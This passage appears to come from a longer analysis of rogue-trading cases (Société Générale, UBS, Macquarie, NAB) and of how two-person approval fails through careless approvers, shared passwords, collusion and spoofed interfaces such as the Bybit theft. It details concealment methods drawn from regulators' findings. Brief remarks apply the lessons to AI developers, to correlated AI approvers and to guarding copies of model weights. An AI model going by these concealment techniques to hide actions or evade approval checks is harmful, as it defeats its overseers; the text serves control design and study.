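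The bank had also told prosecutors that Kerviel used a middle-office colleague's access to the computer system. Société Générale's inspectors examined seven suspected incidents and concluded that the first investigators had misread the evidence. The bank's first corrective measures still included stronger identity checks, including biometrics, which would have done little to stop a trader who logged in as himself. The same plan also included tighter management of access rights, which was more relevant to what had gone wrong.

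### Managers who did not look

Kerviel's direct manager resigned in January 2007, and from 12 January to 1 April nobody did the manager's job. The desk's most senior trader formally approved most of the monthly earnings without any real control over the desk. In March, Kerviel himself approved the earnings of his main trading account.

Kerviel first took positions worth billions during these months, but the vacancy is only part of the explanation, because his hidden position grew about fivefold after a new manager arrived in April. The manager had no specific knowledge of trading. He checked that the desk's net position was within its limit, but this did not reveal the trades Kerviel had concealed. He did not regularly consult the database of the day's trades or the tool that explained profits and losses. Société Générale's inspectors thought that doing so would have exposed the fraud.

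Demand for cash was another clue, as it had been at Barings. From April 2007, Kerviel's main account required on average a quarter of the net deposits that the equity derivatives division paid to its Frankfurt broker, the subsidiary Fimat. In early November its share reached 60 per cent. The staff who arranged the deposits received a daily breakdown by account but worked only from the total, and they did not know that one of the accounts belonged solely to Kerviel's operation. Only one executive, five levels above Kerviel, received a monthly breakdown of the cost.

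In July 2007, Kerviel's second-level manager, the head of the Delta One desk, received a direct warning when he learned of two loans of €500 million to Kerviel's account. He asked only whether Kerviel needed to renew them.

Eurex, the exchange on which Kerviel traded his DAX futures, sent the bank two letters of inquiry in November 2007. One question concerned a purchase of 6,000 DAX contracts in two hours, worth almost €1.2 billion. The professional-ethics department obtained Kerviel's explanations and forwarded them to his direct manager to verify, but the manager did not react. In some of the explanations, Kerviel contradicted Eurex about whether he had been buying or selling, though Eurex was mistaken on that point. The department offered a conference call in its second reply, on 10 December, and Eurex did not respond. As with SIMEX's letter to Barings, the trader under inquiry largely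 supplied the answers to the exchange's questions.

Kerviel was also reluctant to take holidays. The head of Delta One raised this formally four times, in two annual appraisals and on two other occasions in 2007, and accepted Kerviel's repeated references to his father's death as an explanation. The inspectors treated this as a lesser warning, but leave is a useful control because a hidden position needs constant attention. If Kerviel had been away for two weeks, a colleague would have had to answer questions about his trades, and some of the false trades might have reached confirmation before he could cancel them.

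### What the courts decided

Kerviel maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing and tolerated it while he was making money. His managers did tolerate some unauthorised trading. His first manager exchanged emails with him about bets that Kerviel opened and closed within the day, and reprimanded him informally in July 2005 over an overnight position in Allianz shares. The Tribunal de grande instance de Paris noted that the desk often exceeded its risk limit in 2006 and 2007, by up to half in some months.

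Société Générale's inspectors concluded that neither Kerviel's superiors nor his colleagues knew his methods or the size of his positions. The bank had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but his fictitious trades did distort the figures his managers received. The evidence shows that the managers ignored warnings and allowed small breaches, but not that they knew he was betting tens of billions of euros.

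The Paris court convicted Kerviel in October 2010, and the Cour d'appel de Paris (2012) upheld the conviction for breach of trust, forgery and fraudulently entering data into a computer system. He was sentenced to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered to repay the full €4.9 billion. Kerviel has continued to criticise the proceedings. An Assemblée nationale inquiry into judicial independence later heard him, although its chairman said it would not retry the case.

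The Cour de cassation (2014), France's highest criminal court, upheld the conviction and prison sentence but sent the damages back to be reconsidered, ruling that the appeal court should have taken the bank's own faults into account. The banking regulator had already fined Société Générale €4 million in July 2008 for serious weaknesses in its internal controls. In September 2016 the Versailles court of appeal found that those weaknesses had played a major part in the loss and reduced the damages from €4.9 billion to €1 million.

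## UBS and Macquarie: control staff who did not challenge the trader

UBS lost $2.3 billion in September 2011 through Kweku Adoboli, a trader in its London office. As at Société Générale, other people settled and reconciled his trades. UBS also had reports on cancelled and amended trades, of the kind that might have caught Kerviel. Its staff had been finding large discrepancies in Adoboli's records for months.

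The *Final Notice* (2012) from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, gives the fullest account of how UBS missed him. The notice, which fined the bank £29.7 million, relies on an independent investigation that the British and Swiss regulators had told UBS to commission. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, gives its own conclusions in *UBS trading losses in London* (2012).

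Adoboli's desk specialised in exchange-traded funds (ETFs). It also traded shares and futures, partly on the bank's own account. From spring 2011 it could hold a net exposure of up to $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. Most of the loss came from index futures.

### Three ways to hide a position

Suppose Adoboli bought $200 million of index futures on an exchange. He could then enter an internal sale of the same size, to another part of UBS. A real internal trade needs two entries, a sale by one desk and a purchase by another. But the front-office risk system let him enter the other side as "internal" without naming a desk, and did not create the matching purchase. The one-sided sale then offset the real futures in the risk system, as Kerviel's fictitious trades had done in Eliot. Because the sale was supposedly internal, there was no outside firm to contradict him.

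He also entered real trades late. The futures were already in the settlement system, but their profits and losses did not appear in the risk system until he added them there, so he could choose when they appeared.

His remaining method was to invent ETF trades. Some had false prices, and no filter flagged trades that were unusually large or far from the market price. Others had deferred settlement dates, and he cancelled them before settlement, much as Kerviel had done.

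UBS had a report that identified deferred trades so that the back office could confirm them promptly. An outsourcing provider in India maintained it, according to The Hindu, which quoted FINMA's full report. The UBS report did not work from May to November 2009. It failed again in November 2010, and nobody at UBS noticed for about 10 months.

Adoboli sometimes hid profits as well as losses. He kept some of the profits in an undeclared fund he called the "umbrella" and released them on bad days. John Hughes, the desk's most senior trader, knew about the umbrella from January 2011, according to the *Final Notice* (2014) in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the FSA's successor, banned him from the industry. Hughes usually reported the desk's daily profit and loss to the bank, and he knew the figures were false. In April he asked Adoboli for money from the umbrella to cover a loss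 of his own. He later admitted he had been "lying every day". The FCA thought his silence had kept UBS from identifying the unauthorised trading, although its findings about him concern the umbrella, not the hidden losses.

### A supervisor in New York

In April 2011 UBS moved the ETF desk to a new division. The old supervisor had sat near the traders in London, but the new one worked in the United States. UBS planned to transfer the desk's supporting staff and systems gradually and had not finished when it discovered the loss.

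The desk's net revenue was $9 million in all of 2010. It rose to $21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and stood at $52 million by the second quarter. Managers expected some increase because they had raised the desk's risk limits, but revenue grew several times more than the limits did, and they did not ask how.

Between 23 June and 15 July the desk exceeded its limits four times. On one occasion Adoboli told his manager that he had made $6 million from a position of more than $200 million, over twice even the daytime limit. FINMA found that the manager congratulated him first and only later reminded him that he needed permission. Two of the other breaches led to no specific action. UBS also gave Adoboli pay rises and bonuses and accepted him onto a junior management programme, although he had clearly and repeatedly broken compliance rules.

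UBS had a computer system, the Supervisory Control Portal, that could list cancelled, amended and late trades for a supervisor to approve. The list for ETF trades went to the desk's former supervisor in London. The list for futures trades did not work until 26 August 2011, 19 days before the discovery, and after that it went only to the traders on the desk, including Adoboli.

The former supervisor acknowledged the warnings that reached him, which may have made it look as if someone was dealing with them. Operations staff could also have used the portal to flag items for a supervisor, but apparently they never did.

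### Helping the trader to clear breaks

UBS's operations division was responsible for confirmations and reconciliations, and two internal reconciliations showed that the one-sided futures had no counterparty. One of these trades appeared on the daily list of exceptions from the middle of July until Adoboli reversed it in August. A junior employee had accepted his explanation. Because the reversal cleared the exception, nobody mentioned it to Product Control, the finance team that checked profits and losses.

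The FSA blamed the failure to challenge the trader partly on operations staff seeing themselves as a support service. They helped traders clear breaks using whatever explanation the traders gave, and did not properly analyse how each break had cleared. Kerviel had benefited from the same habit. Much of the information they sent to managers was about efficiency and was not designed to reveal a pattern in one trader's breaks.

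The desk had also caused so many breaks in the past that junior staff seem to have expected more of them, and so they investigated less. From June 2011 the unexplained amounts sometimes exceeded $1 billion.

Some middle-office staff hoped to become traders, as Kerviel had done, and the FSA thought this may have led them to side with the front office. This is plausible but unproven, because the independent investigation made no findings about particular employees. Staff can also want to please the people they serve even if they don't hope to join them, and security staff at an AI developer may feel the same pressure to please its researchers.

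Even a clerk who wanted to challenge Adoboli might have struggled. FINMA concluded that UBS's control functions understood too little about the trading to question it. They also did not combine what each knew, which was a problem at Société Générale too.

Product Control could suspend a profit or loss, leaving it out of the day's result while someone corrected an apparent booking error. Traders typically requested these suspensions themselves. In August 2011 Adoboli asked for suspensions worth $1.6 billion, and the junior product controller did not properly challenge them or take them to a superior. Until 18 August the daily profit-and-loss report did not show suspensions separately, so a manager could not have spotted them there.

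By then managers were also hearing about the breaks. On 8 August they learned that Adoboli had entered futures trades late. His supervisor spoke to him and told the operations division that he would correct the positions that day, but did not ask how they had arisen.

On 19 August the supervisor heard about the one-sided internal futures. Adoboli said he was building a position for an ETF provider and had been too busy to enter the ETFs, so he had used internal futures instead. His managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable but did not properly investigate whether his explanation was true.

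A month-end balance sheet check had found an unexplained discrepancy of 209 million Swiss francs on the trading desk. UBS formally asked Adoboli about it on 24 August, and an operational risk committee concluded that no money was at risk. He cleared the discrepancy a week later, and on 1 September the operations division confirmed that no position remained. UBS discovered the loss on 14 September, and police arrested him the same day.

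A London court convicted Adoboli of two counts of fraud in November 2012, acquitted him of false accounting and sentenced him to seven years in prison. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2015), which banned him from the industry, gives the loss as $2.25 billion, slightly below the figure usually reported.

### The review UBS had already done

In July 2008, because of what had happened at Société Générale that January, UBS's Operational Risk Control team reviewed the bank's exposure to a large loss from unauthorised trading. The team took into account guidance that the FSA had published in March. It concluded that UBS could not prevent unauthorised trading entirely, but it found no evidence of weaknesses that someone could systematically exploit over an extended period.

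The team did list four concerns. UBS gave the findings to the FSA, which was satisfied with the bank's plans to fix the weaknesses. Operational Risk Control completed a follow-up review in December 2010.

| Concern in July 2008 | Follow-up in December 2010 | What happened in summer 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on cancelled and amended trades did not reveal abnormal patterns | The Supervisory Control Portal had made it easier for supervisors to identify them | The ETF report went to the former supervisor, and the futures report did not work until 26 August |
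| Supervisors lacked useful information | The portal had improved reporting and supervision | The new supervisor did not receive the reports on altered trades |
| Control staff did not challenge traders enough | Communication and training had addressed the problem | Control staff accepted Adoboli's explanations |
| The ETF business was complex and might need its own review | UBS did not need one, because a recent internal audit had covered the desk | The $2.3 billion loss arose on the ETF desk |

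The reviewers had identified the right concerns and the right desk, but their reassuring conclusion seems inconsistent with the concerns they listed. If reports on altered trades are ineffective and control staff seldom challenge traders, a trader can alter his trades and explain them away, perhaps for years.

The independent investigation found that Adoboli began hiding trades in December 2008, five months after the first review, although the amounts were much smaller before June 2011. By the time of the follow-up, he had been hiding trades for about two years, and the report on deferred trades had recently stopped working for the second time. Judging by the FSA's description, UBS received credit in the follow-up for installing software and training staff. A better test would have been to enter a suspicious trade and see whether anyone questioned it.

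The FSA does not identify the audit that persuaded UBS not to examine the ETF business. But in June 2010 the bank's internal auditors had found that supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed, and that nobody in compliance monitored how supervisors dealt with the portal's alerts. They rated these issues medium risk, so the board's committees did not hear about them. The auditors could also close medium-risk issues on documentary evidence, without testing whether the solution worked, and they closed all of the issues they had found.

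In July 2011 the auditors raised a more serious issue about who was responsible for checking that the portal received complete data. UBS set a deadline of 31 December to resolve it, but lost the money before then.

The FSA had also fined UBS £8 million in 2009 over its wealth-management business in London. Among other faults, the bank had supervised employees poorly, challenged them too little and responded badly to warning signs. The FSA later criticised the bank for not properly considering whether other parts of the London branch had the same problems.

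### Macquarie's junior trader

Macquarie, an Australian bank, had a smaller but similar case a decade later. Travis Klein joined it as a graduate in 2017 and traded derivatives on freight, iron ore, steel and coal in London. In June 2020, after he had lost money on freight, his supervisors asked him to reduce his risk and take on no more for two weeks. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Klein, he believed that reducing it would take weeks because the freight market had too few buyers and sellers, and he did not want to disappoint his supervisors. He entered fictitious trades to make the risk look smaller, expecting the deception to last a day.

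Over 20 months, Klein recorded 426 fictitious trades that existed only in Macquarie's own systems, and his real positions cost the bank about $57.8 million to unwind. The FCA fined the bank's London branch £13 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). It banned Klein from the industry but did not fine him, because he showed that any fine would cause him serious financial hardship.

Klein got round three controls. One was the daily futures reconciliation, in which operations staff compared the trades in Macquarie's risk system with data from the exchanges. His fictitious trades had no match, so they showed up as breaks. At first he left the breaks open for several days and then cancelled the trades. But the reconciliation excluded trades with future clearing dates. On 16 June 2020, the day before the fictitious trades began, an operations employee had told him that future dates would avoid breaks, when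 they were discussing trades that would reach the exchange later. From late July, Klein gave the fictitious trades future clearing dates and kept moving the dates forward, which he could do because traders could edit their own entries.

In May 2021 a supervisor asked Klein why he had closed a trade, reopened it the next day and then changed its date. Klein replied that he had cleared it from the reconciliation report. By November at least one operations employee knew Klein was using future dates, but Klein continued for another three months.

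As the second control, Product Control compared Klein's daily estimate of his profit or loss with its own figure. Staff had to investigate backdated trades only if their net effect exceeded $50,000. Two weeks before the fraud began, Klein asked them what the threshold was, and they told him. He then created fictitious trades that offset each other to keep the desk's net effect below the threshold.

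When he could not stay below the threshold, he contacted junior staff privately and offered an explanation before they asked. On 23 November 2021 he replaced some of his fictitious trades with 23 new ones, which produced over $50 million of backdated entries. He blamed an error in the close-out date and asked Product Control to leave $579,000 out of the day's result, claiming he had entered a wrong price. The adjustment made Product Control's figure match his, and nobody challenged him.

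The third was an independent valuation team, which was supposed to obtain market quotes from brokers or test any that came from traders. Some of its members took quotes from Klein without checking them. He supplied 73 and falsified at least 46 of them. Daiwa's inspectors had made much the same mistake when they obtained Bankers Trust's statements through Iguchi's department.

### Weaknesses Macquarie knew about

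Macquarie also had a weekly report on cancelled, amended and backdated trades. Klein was responsible for 9,269 of the 13,311 such changes (70 per cent) on his desk between June 2020 and December 2021, though some of these came from legitimate trading.

His supervisors did not notice, because until May 2021 the report's summary left out futures that went through a clearing house. After that, these trades appeared in a spreadsheet with thousands of lines, but the summary still did not highlight them. Macquarie had assumed that the daily reconciliation would catch any problems, but it skipped trades with future clearing dates. A committee approved this arrangement in November 2020, when questions about the reconciliation were still unresolved.

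UBS and Macquarie both had a review of cancelled trades, but neither bank caught its trader that way. To be useful, such a review has to cover every type of trade and go to someone independent who can see how many changes each trader has made.

Macquarie knew about many of these faults before Klein's first fictitious trade. External reviews in December 2019 and January 2020 had criticised its controls against unauthorised trading. In February 2020 its internal auditors found gaps in the reports on altered trades and noted that supervisors received no analysis of trends. The bank had also identified the design flaws in the futures reconciliation.

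Macquarie set up "Project Papa" to make the improvements, but gave the project few dedicated staff and no clear overall plan. Internal audit did not formally examine the project until September 2021 and reported in January 2022. The FCA thought the improvements would probably have exposed Klein much earlier. It added in its press release, *MBL fined £13m for serious control failures*, that timely action could have greatly reduced the cost or avoided it.

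On 23 February 2022 Klein closed and reopened a fictitious trade, and a routine risk report showed that he had exceeded a limit. He confessed when supervisors confronted him the next day. Macquarie (2024) said after the fine that it had detected and reported the trading itself, that only one person was involved and that the loss was not material to the group. The FCA's account is consistent with this. However, the same weak controls covered all trading on the metals and bulks desk, so the bank was relying on the honesty of everyone else there.

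### The five cases compared

Each period in the table starts with the earliest concealment that investigators identified. The hidden trading at Société Générale and UBS lasted about as long as it did at Barings, even though Leeson ran his own back office and Kerviel and Adoboli did not. This is weak evidence against separating duties, because banks where separation stopped a fraud early would not appear in a list of large losses.

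| Bank and trader | Who held which duties | Check that existed | Signal that staff missed | Time to discovery | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barings, Leeson | Leeson traded and ran the back office | Reconciliation with SIMEX's records, which Leeson signed off | Requests for margin that matched no known position | About 2 years 7 months | £927 million |
| Daiwa, Iguchi | Iguchi traded and headed the custody department | Comparison of the ledger with Bankers Trust's statements, which Iguchi forged | Regulators' criticism of the branch's controls in 1992 and 1993 | About 11 years | $1.1 billion |
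| Société Générale, Kerviel | Kerviel traded and others settled, but he could cancel trades alone and the software let traders enter provisions | Confirmation, and monthly reconciliation with ClickOptions | Discrepancies with ClickOptions of up to €1.1 billion | About 2½ years | €4.9 billion |
| UBS, Adoboli | Adoboli traded, and separate teams reconciled trades and checked profits | Reconciliation, and reports on altered trades | Unexplained amounts of over $1 billion, and $1.6 billion of suspensions | About 2 years 9 months | $2.3 billion |
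| Macquarie, Klein | Klein traded and separate teams checked him, but he could edit his entries and supplied quotes for valuing his positions | Futures reconciliation, profit-and-loss checks and independent valuation | 70 per cent of the desk's altered trades | 20 months | $57.8 million |

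## How two-person approval fails

Control staff at UBS and Macquarie questioned trades that had already been recorded, whereas two-person approval is meant to stop a bad request before it takes effect. The second person adds protection only if she is honest, checks the request, does not share her login and sees the action the system will actually carry out.

### The arithmetic of a second person

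Suppose 100 employees can each send money out of a bank without a second person's approval, and each has a 0.001 probability of being willing to steal in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is willing that year is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent.

The bank then divides them into 50 people who can only request payments and 50 who can only approve them. A thief among the requesters now needs an accomplice among the approvers. The chance that a group of 50 contains at least one willing person is q = 1 − (1 − p)^50, or 4.9 per cent. The chance that both groups do is q², or 0.24 per cent, so the division reduces the risk by a factor of 40.

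This assumes that honest approvers stop every false request. Let w be the probability that an honest approver approves one. A willing requester succeeds if he has an accomplice (probability q), or if he has none and an honest approver approves the request (probability (1 − q) × w).

| Arrangement | Formula | Chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people can each act alone | 1 − (1 − p)^100 | 9.5% |
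| Honest approvers stop every false request | q² | 0.24% |
| Honest approvers pass one false request in ten | q × (q + (1 − q) × w), with w = 0.1 | 0.7% |
| Honest approvers pass half of them | The same, with w = 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Honest approvers pass all of them | The same, with w = 1, which equals q | 4.9% |

Approvers who agree to everything do not reduce the risk themselves. The risk halves because only 50 people can now start a payment instead of 100, and the bank could have achieved that by taking the permission away from the other 50 without adding approvers.

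Keeping the groups fixed also lowers the risk. If all 100 employees could both request payments and approve each other's, any two willing people could collude, and the risk would be 0.46 per cent, about twice that with separate groups.

Nobody knows the value of p. Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *A midnight arrest and the anatomy of a bank fraud*, reports that senior Indian bankers guess that about one per cent of a bank's annual recruits are insider fraudsters, but notes that there are no official data. With p = 0.01, the chance of a theft is 63 per cent when everyone can act alone and 16 per cent with two perfectly vigilant groups. Two-person approval reduces the risk only fourfold in this case, because a dishonest requester can find a dishonest approver much more easily than when p is lower.

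### Approval on trust

A former manager at Deutsche Bank in Frankfurt confessed in August 2026 to taking more than €690,000 from about six wealthy clients over roughly a year and a half. According to Veja's *Ex-chefe do Deutsche Bank confessa desvio de US$ 730 mil* (2026), the bank required two employees to approve transfers above a certain amount. The manager altered clients' emails so they seemed to authorise the payments and sent the money to relatives' accounts that he controlled.

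Colleagues who had worked with the thief for years trusted what he told them, and in some cases they did not phone the client to confirm the order. This account of the lax checks comes from his own testimony, and a defendant has some reason to blame the bank's procedures, but it is plausible because a single call to a client would have exposed a false order. The approver's information came from the email and the requester, and the thief controlled both.

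The manager chose rich clients because he thought they would be slow to notice. When one did notice, he blamed an internal error and repaid the client with money from someone else's account. He had planned to repay everyone with profits from derivatives trading, but lost most of the money. Société Générale's trading assistant, who entered provisions for Kerviel, may also have trusted a familiar colleague.

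Approvers have little reason to stay suspicious. If one request in 10,000 is false, someone who approves everything without looking will be right 9,999 times, finish sooner, and annoy fewer people. To measure its own value of w, a bank would have to send its approvers false requests and count how many they approve.

Repeated attempts make even a low value of w dangerous. The largest Frankfurt transfer was about $95,000, so the manager must have made at least eight. Suppose honest approvers pass one false request in ten and return the others for correction. A thief who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one request through, and the 0.7 per cent risk in the table rises to about 3.3 per cent. An approver who refuses a suspicious request therefore needs to report it to someone who will ask why the requester made it.

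### Shared credentials

The software that enforces two-person approval can check only that two user accounts were involved. At a busy Mumbai branch of an Indian state-owned bank, the chief manager gave an officer her login and password so that he could submit the end-of-day reports on time. He could then initiate a transaction under his own login and authorise it under hers.

The officer, whose name Bandyopadhyay changed, allegedly took ₹16 crore (160 million rupees) over three years. He transferred money out of dormant accounts, which auditors seldom examined. He also cashed in fixed deposits early, using receipts that elderly customers had handed him. In custody he said he had lost everything on betting apps.

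No internal or external audit caught him. He had worked at the branch for years without taking a day's leave, until his father fell ill and he had to go home. The colleague who covered his desk found unusual withdrawals from dormant accounts. Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays had been a similar warning sign.

Suppose that in the earlier example five of the 50 requesters know an approver's password because it was shared for convenience. The chance that at least one of those five is willing to steal is 1 − 0.999^5, or 0.5 per cent, which is about twice the risk from all the possible pairs of accomplices combined.

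Stronger identity checks would help more here than at Société Générale, where the trader mostly logged in as himself. A manager cannot give a colleague her fingerprint as easily as her password, but she can still log in and leave the colleague at the keyboard. The bank would also need to remove the reason for sharing, which was that the reports were due and only she could submit them.

Punjab National Bank is a much larger and less clear-cut case. In February 2018 the Indian state-owned bank disclosed fraudulent transactions of about $1.8 billion at a single Mumbai branch. Staff had issued guarantees on behalf of jewellery companies, and overseas branches of other Indian banks relied on those guarantees to lend money. The guarantees went out over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions, but nobody entered them in the bank's core system.

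Press reports of the investigation described employees sharing SWIFT passwords. Police also arrested several employees on suspicion of taking part, so collusion may have mattered as much as password sharing. Either way, the bank could have compared the messages it had sent with the guarantees in its ledger. The scheme came to light only after a deputy manager at its centre retired and his successors asked the companies for collateral.

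### Collusion

National Australia Bank lost A$360 million on currency options in January 2004 (Thomson and Jain, 2006, *Corporate Governance Failure And Its Impact On National Australia Bank's Performance*). Four traders on one desk had hidden their losses with fictitious trades. PricewaterhouseCoopers investigated for the bank and found that the traders had gone undetected for up to three months (The Irish Times, *NAB traders exploited loopholes*).

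The traders had bet on the US dollar, which fell by about ten cents against the Australian dollar. *NAB 'rogue' currency options trader receives 16-month prison sentence*, from the trade publication Risk, reports that one of them, Gianni Gray, allegedly helped another enter a fictitious option trade with a false profit of more than US$111 million. Gray pleaded guilty. He had received a £36,000 bonus for a year in which the true result was a loss of A$5 million, and he had helped secure bonuses for others on the team.

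All four men were traders, so the collusion did not include the clerks who checked their trades. Because the four colluded, none of the people closest to the false trades would report them. Weak checks elsewhere also let the false trades continue. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, the country's banking regulator, found gaps in how the back office validated trades, no formal policy for breaches of limits, and line managers who ignored warnings from the bank's own risk system (*NAB releases Apra report*).

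The NZ Herald reported that two of the traders, David Bullen and Vincent Ficarra, told the court they had believed the practice was common and that they were following instructions. Luke Duffy, who pleaded guilty, headed the desk. The court convicted Bullen and Ficarra, but their defence illustrates why any rule requiring a second person's approval is weak when that person takes orders from the first.

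The conspiracy failed when junior employees reported the traders to management (Finextra's *NAB purges staff as PwC rogue trading report slams systems and culture*). Gray then agreed to give evidence against Bullen and Ficarra in return for a lighter sentence. One of the main advantages of forcing a thief to find an accomplice is that every extra participant may talk.

Collusion is common among the frauds that companies discover. *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which 51.4 per cent of internal frauds had more than one perpetrator. In a 2016 KPMG analysis of 750 fraudsters, 62 per cent had colluded, and the colluders tended to be more senior and longer-serving than those who acted alone. These figures do not show how often approval rules deter people from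 attempting fraud, and they may overstate collusion if frauds with several participants are easier to discover.

### Recruitment by an outsider

The fortyfold reduction in the first example holds only if one requester's willingness does not change the chance that an approver is also willing. An outsider who recruits staff breaks that condition, because he can approach both requesters and approvers in the same year.

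Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a criminal group or a foreign government tries to recruit the 100 employees. If it does, each employee is willing with probability 0.05. If it does not, the probability is 0.0005. Averaged over both possibilities, each employee is still willing with a probability of almost exactly 0.001. The chance that both groups contain a willing person becomes:

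0.01 × (1 − 0.95^50)² + 0.99 × (1 − 0.9995^50)² = 0.91 per cent

This is nearly four times the original 0.24 per cent, although the average employee is no less honest. In a year with a recruiter, the chance of finding a willing person in each group is 85 per cent. The risk when everyone can act alone is now 5.8 per cent, so two-person approval reduces it about sixfold, rather than fortyfold as it had seemed.

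Outsiders sometimes get help from several people at one bank. In a September 2025 case in Alwar, India, about half a dozen employees of a large private bank allegedly helped open fake accounts, which cybercriminals then used to move money. Bandyopadhyay puts the size of the network at ₹500 crore.

A dishonest employee can also recruit an approver. If he succeeded half the time, the risk would be 2.6 per cent, the same as if honest approvers approved half of all false requests. It is equally doubtful that AI agents acting as approvers would be independent, since copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

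One defence against collusion is to have the system choose the approver at random, so that a requester cannot send every request to an accomplice. If honest approvers stop every false request, a thief with one attempt succeeds only if the system chooses someone willing to collude. The overall risk in the original example then falls from 0.24 per cent to about 0.005 per cent. Random selection helps much less when honest approvers are careless. If they pass one false request in ten, the risk falls only from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent.

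### Experiments with one official and two

Economists have used laboratory bribery games to test whether two people are harder to corrupt than one. In several of these experiments, groups were more corrupt than individuals.

In Schikora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), 192 participants in Munich played ten rounds for real money. One player could offer an official a bribe of up to 12 units, and the experimenter tripled the amount offered. An official who accepted could then spend 4 units on a favour that earned the briber 16 units and cost the public 24. The experimenter took those 24 units either from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

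In half the sessions, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and decided again. If they disagreed a second time, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still did not agree, the deal did not go ahead, so either official could veto it.

Single officials completed 25 per cent of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47 per cent when each official received the full tripled bribe and 42 per cent when the two had to share it. Both differences from single officials were statistically significant. If the officials in a pair had decided independently, a veto could only have reduced corruption. Pairs were especially likely to complete a deal when the bribe was large.

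Schikora's explanation is that two people were better than one at working out which choices earned the most over ten rounds. An official who took the bribe and did nothing in return saved 4 units, but the briber might then stop paying. The result therefore partly measures how reliably officials kept a corrupt bargain. If a lone official took the bribe and broke his promise, the deal counted as failed, although most employers would still consider him dishonest.

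*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, whether giving or taking bribes. German women, however, were less corrupt in groups. The replication file, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students at Kassel and Nankai universities.

In contrast, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, added the second person on the briber's side. Requiring two bribers to agree made no difference to bribes in a single round, but reduced them when the game was repeated. The two bribers could not communicate, unlike the groups in the other two experiments.

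Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested communication separately, using a game in which a firm could offer two officials a bribe and nobody gained unless both accepted. Some pairs could chat for 30 seconds before deciding, and the others could not communicate.

| | Officials who accepted | Both accepting, if independent | Bribes both accepted |
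|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Chat | 52% | 27% | 41% |

Chatting barely changed how many officials took the bribe, but it made the two officials in a pair much more likely to make the same choice. The silent pairs behaved as the independence formula predicts. This evidence is suggestive, because it comes from a student's seminar paper with 177 participants, who received snacks as payment. The experiment also had no lone officials for comparison. If a lone official had accepted half of the bribes, as individuals in the silent pairs did, a pair that chatted would still have been slightly harder to corrupt than a lone official.

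*Collaborative dishonesty*, a meta-analysis by Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), combined many experiments in which people could cheat together. Leib wrote afterwards that dishonesty spreads between members of a group, and that groups are more honest when they believe their lies will harm someone.

Accomplices also have reason to fear each other. Andrighetto and colleagues had 378 students in Rome play a game in which two people could lie about dice rolls to earn more, but the second could also lie to take the first player's share. When players could see what everyone in their group of six had recently reported, 39 per cent of partnerships reached the most profitable joint lie, compared with about 10 per cent when they could see only their current partner's last report. Colleagues who have worked together for years know far more about each other than these students did, which is a reason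 to change who approves whose requests.

These experiments are more relevant to collusion than to ordinary approval, because the second official in a bribery game gains by agreeing, whereas an employee who approves a false payment usually gets nothing unless somebody has recruited her. The students also played for small sums and had no careers to lose. The experiments do not measure how often an honest approver spots a forged email, so they give no estimate of w. They do undermine the claim that a second signature makes corruption unlikely regardless of who the two people are and how well they know each other.

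### Approvers who see the wrong transaction

An outsider can get past two-person approval without recruiting an insider by deceiving or impersonating the approvers. In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the network of Bangladesh Bank, Bangladesh's central bank, used stolen SWIFT credentials to send 35 payment instructions, worth $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the bank kept an account. The credentials were valid, so the New York Fed had no technical reason to reject the instructions.

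Five payments totalling $101 million went through. One, for $20 million to Sri Lanka, was returned after a bank on the route queried a misspelt name. The remaining $81 million reached the Philippines, and most of it disappeared. The New York bank held the other 30 payments, partly because a word in an address matched a name on a sanctions list.

Staff in Dhaka normally received a printed copy of each SWIFT message, which they could have checked against the payments they meant to make. The thieves' malware altered the local records and disabled the printer, and staff at first took the printer failure for an ordinary fault. The thieves defeated both the approval and the reconciliation that should have caught its failure, because both ran on computers they controlled.

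Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its customers' ether, a digital currency, in a wallet that released funds only after several employees had each signed with a separate key. On 21 February 2025 the authorised employees signed what looked like a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets. The instruction instead gave control of the first wallet to thieves, who took about $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

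The thieves obtained the signatures without stealing the signers' keys. They had compromised a developer's computer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to prepare its transactions, and changed the code behind the web page the signers used. The page displayed one transaction and sent another for signature. The signers' hardware devices received the second transaction but did not display it in an easily understood form.

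Extra signers would not have helped Bybit, because its signers, though separate people with separate keys, all relied on the same altered page to see what they were signing. Three approvers would all miss a fraud only one time in a thousand if each had an independent one-in-ten chance of missing it, but a shared altered page misleads all of them at once.

A signer could have detected the substitution by decoding the instruction on a separate computer, with software from a different supplier, and comparing the result with what the page showed. The same check would be useful for a request to copy model weights, because the screen might show an approved server while the command copies the weights to another.

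## What regulators required, and whether it works

Banking supervisors wrote many of their rules on segregation of duties soon after a large loss. The Federal Reserve sent banks its guidance on compulsory leave in December 1996, the year after the losses at Barings and Daiwa came to light. The FSA published its advice on rogue traders in March 2008, seven weeks after Société Générale announced its loss. Most of these rules are examiners' expectations rather than laws, and a bank that ignores them risks criticism, or a fine for weak controls in general.

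### Conflicting duties

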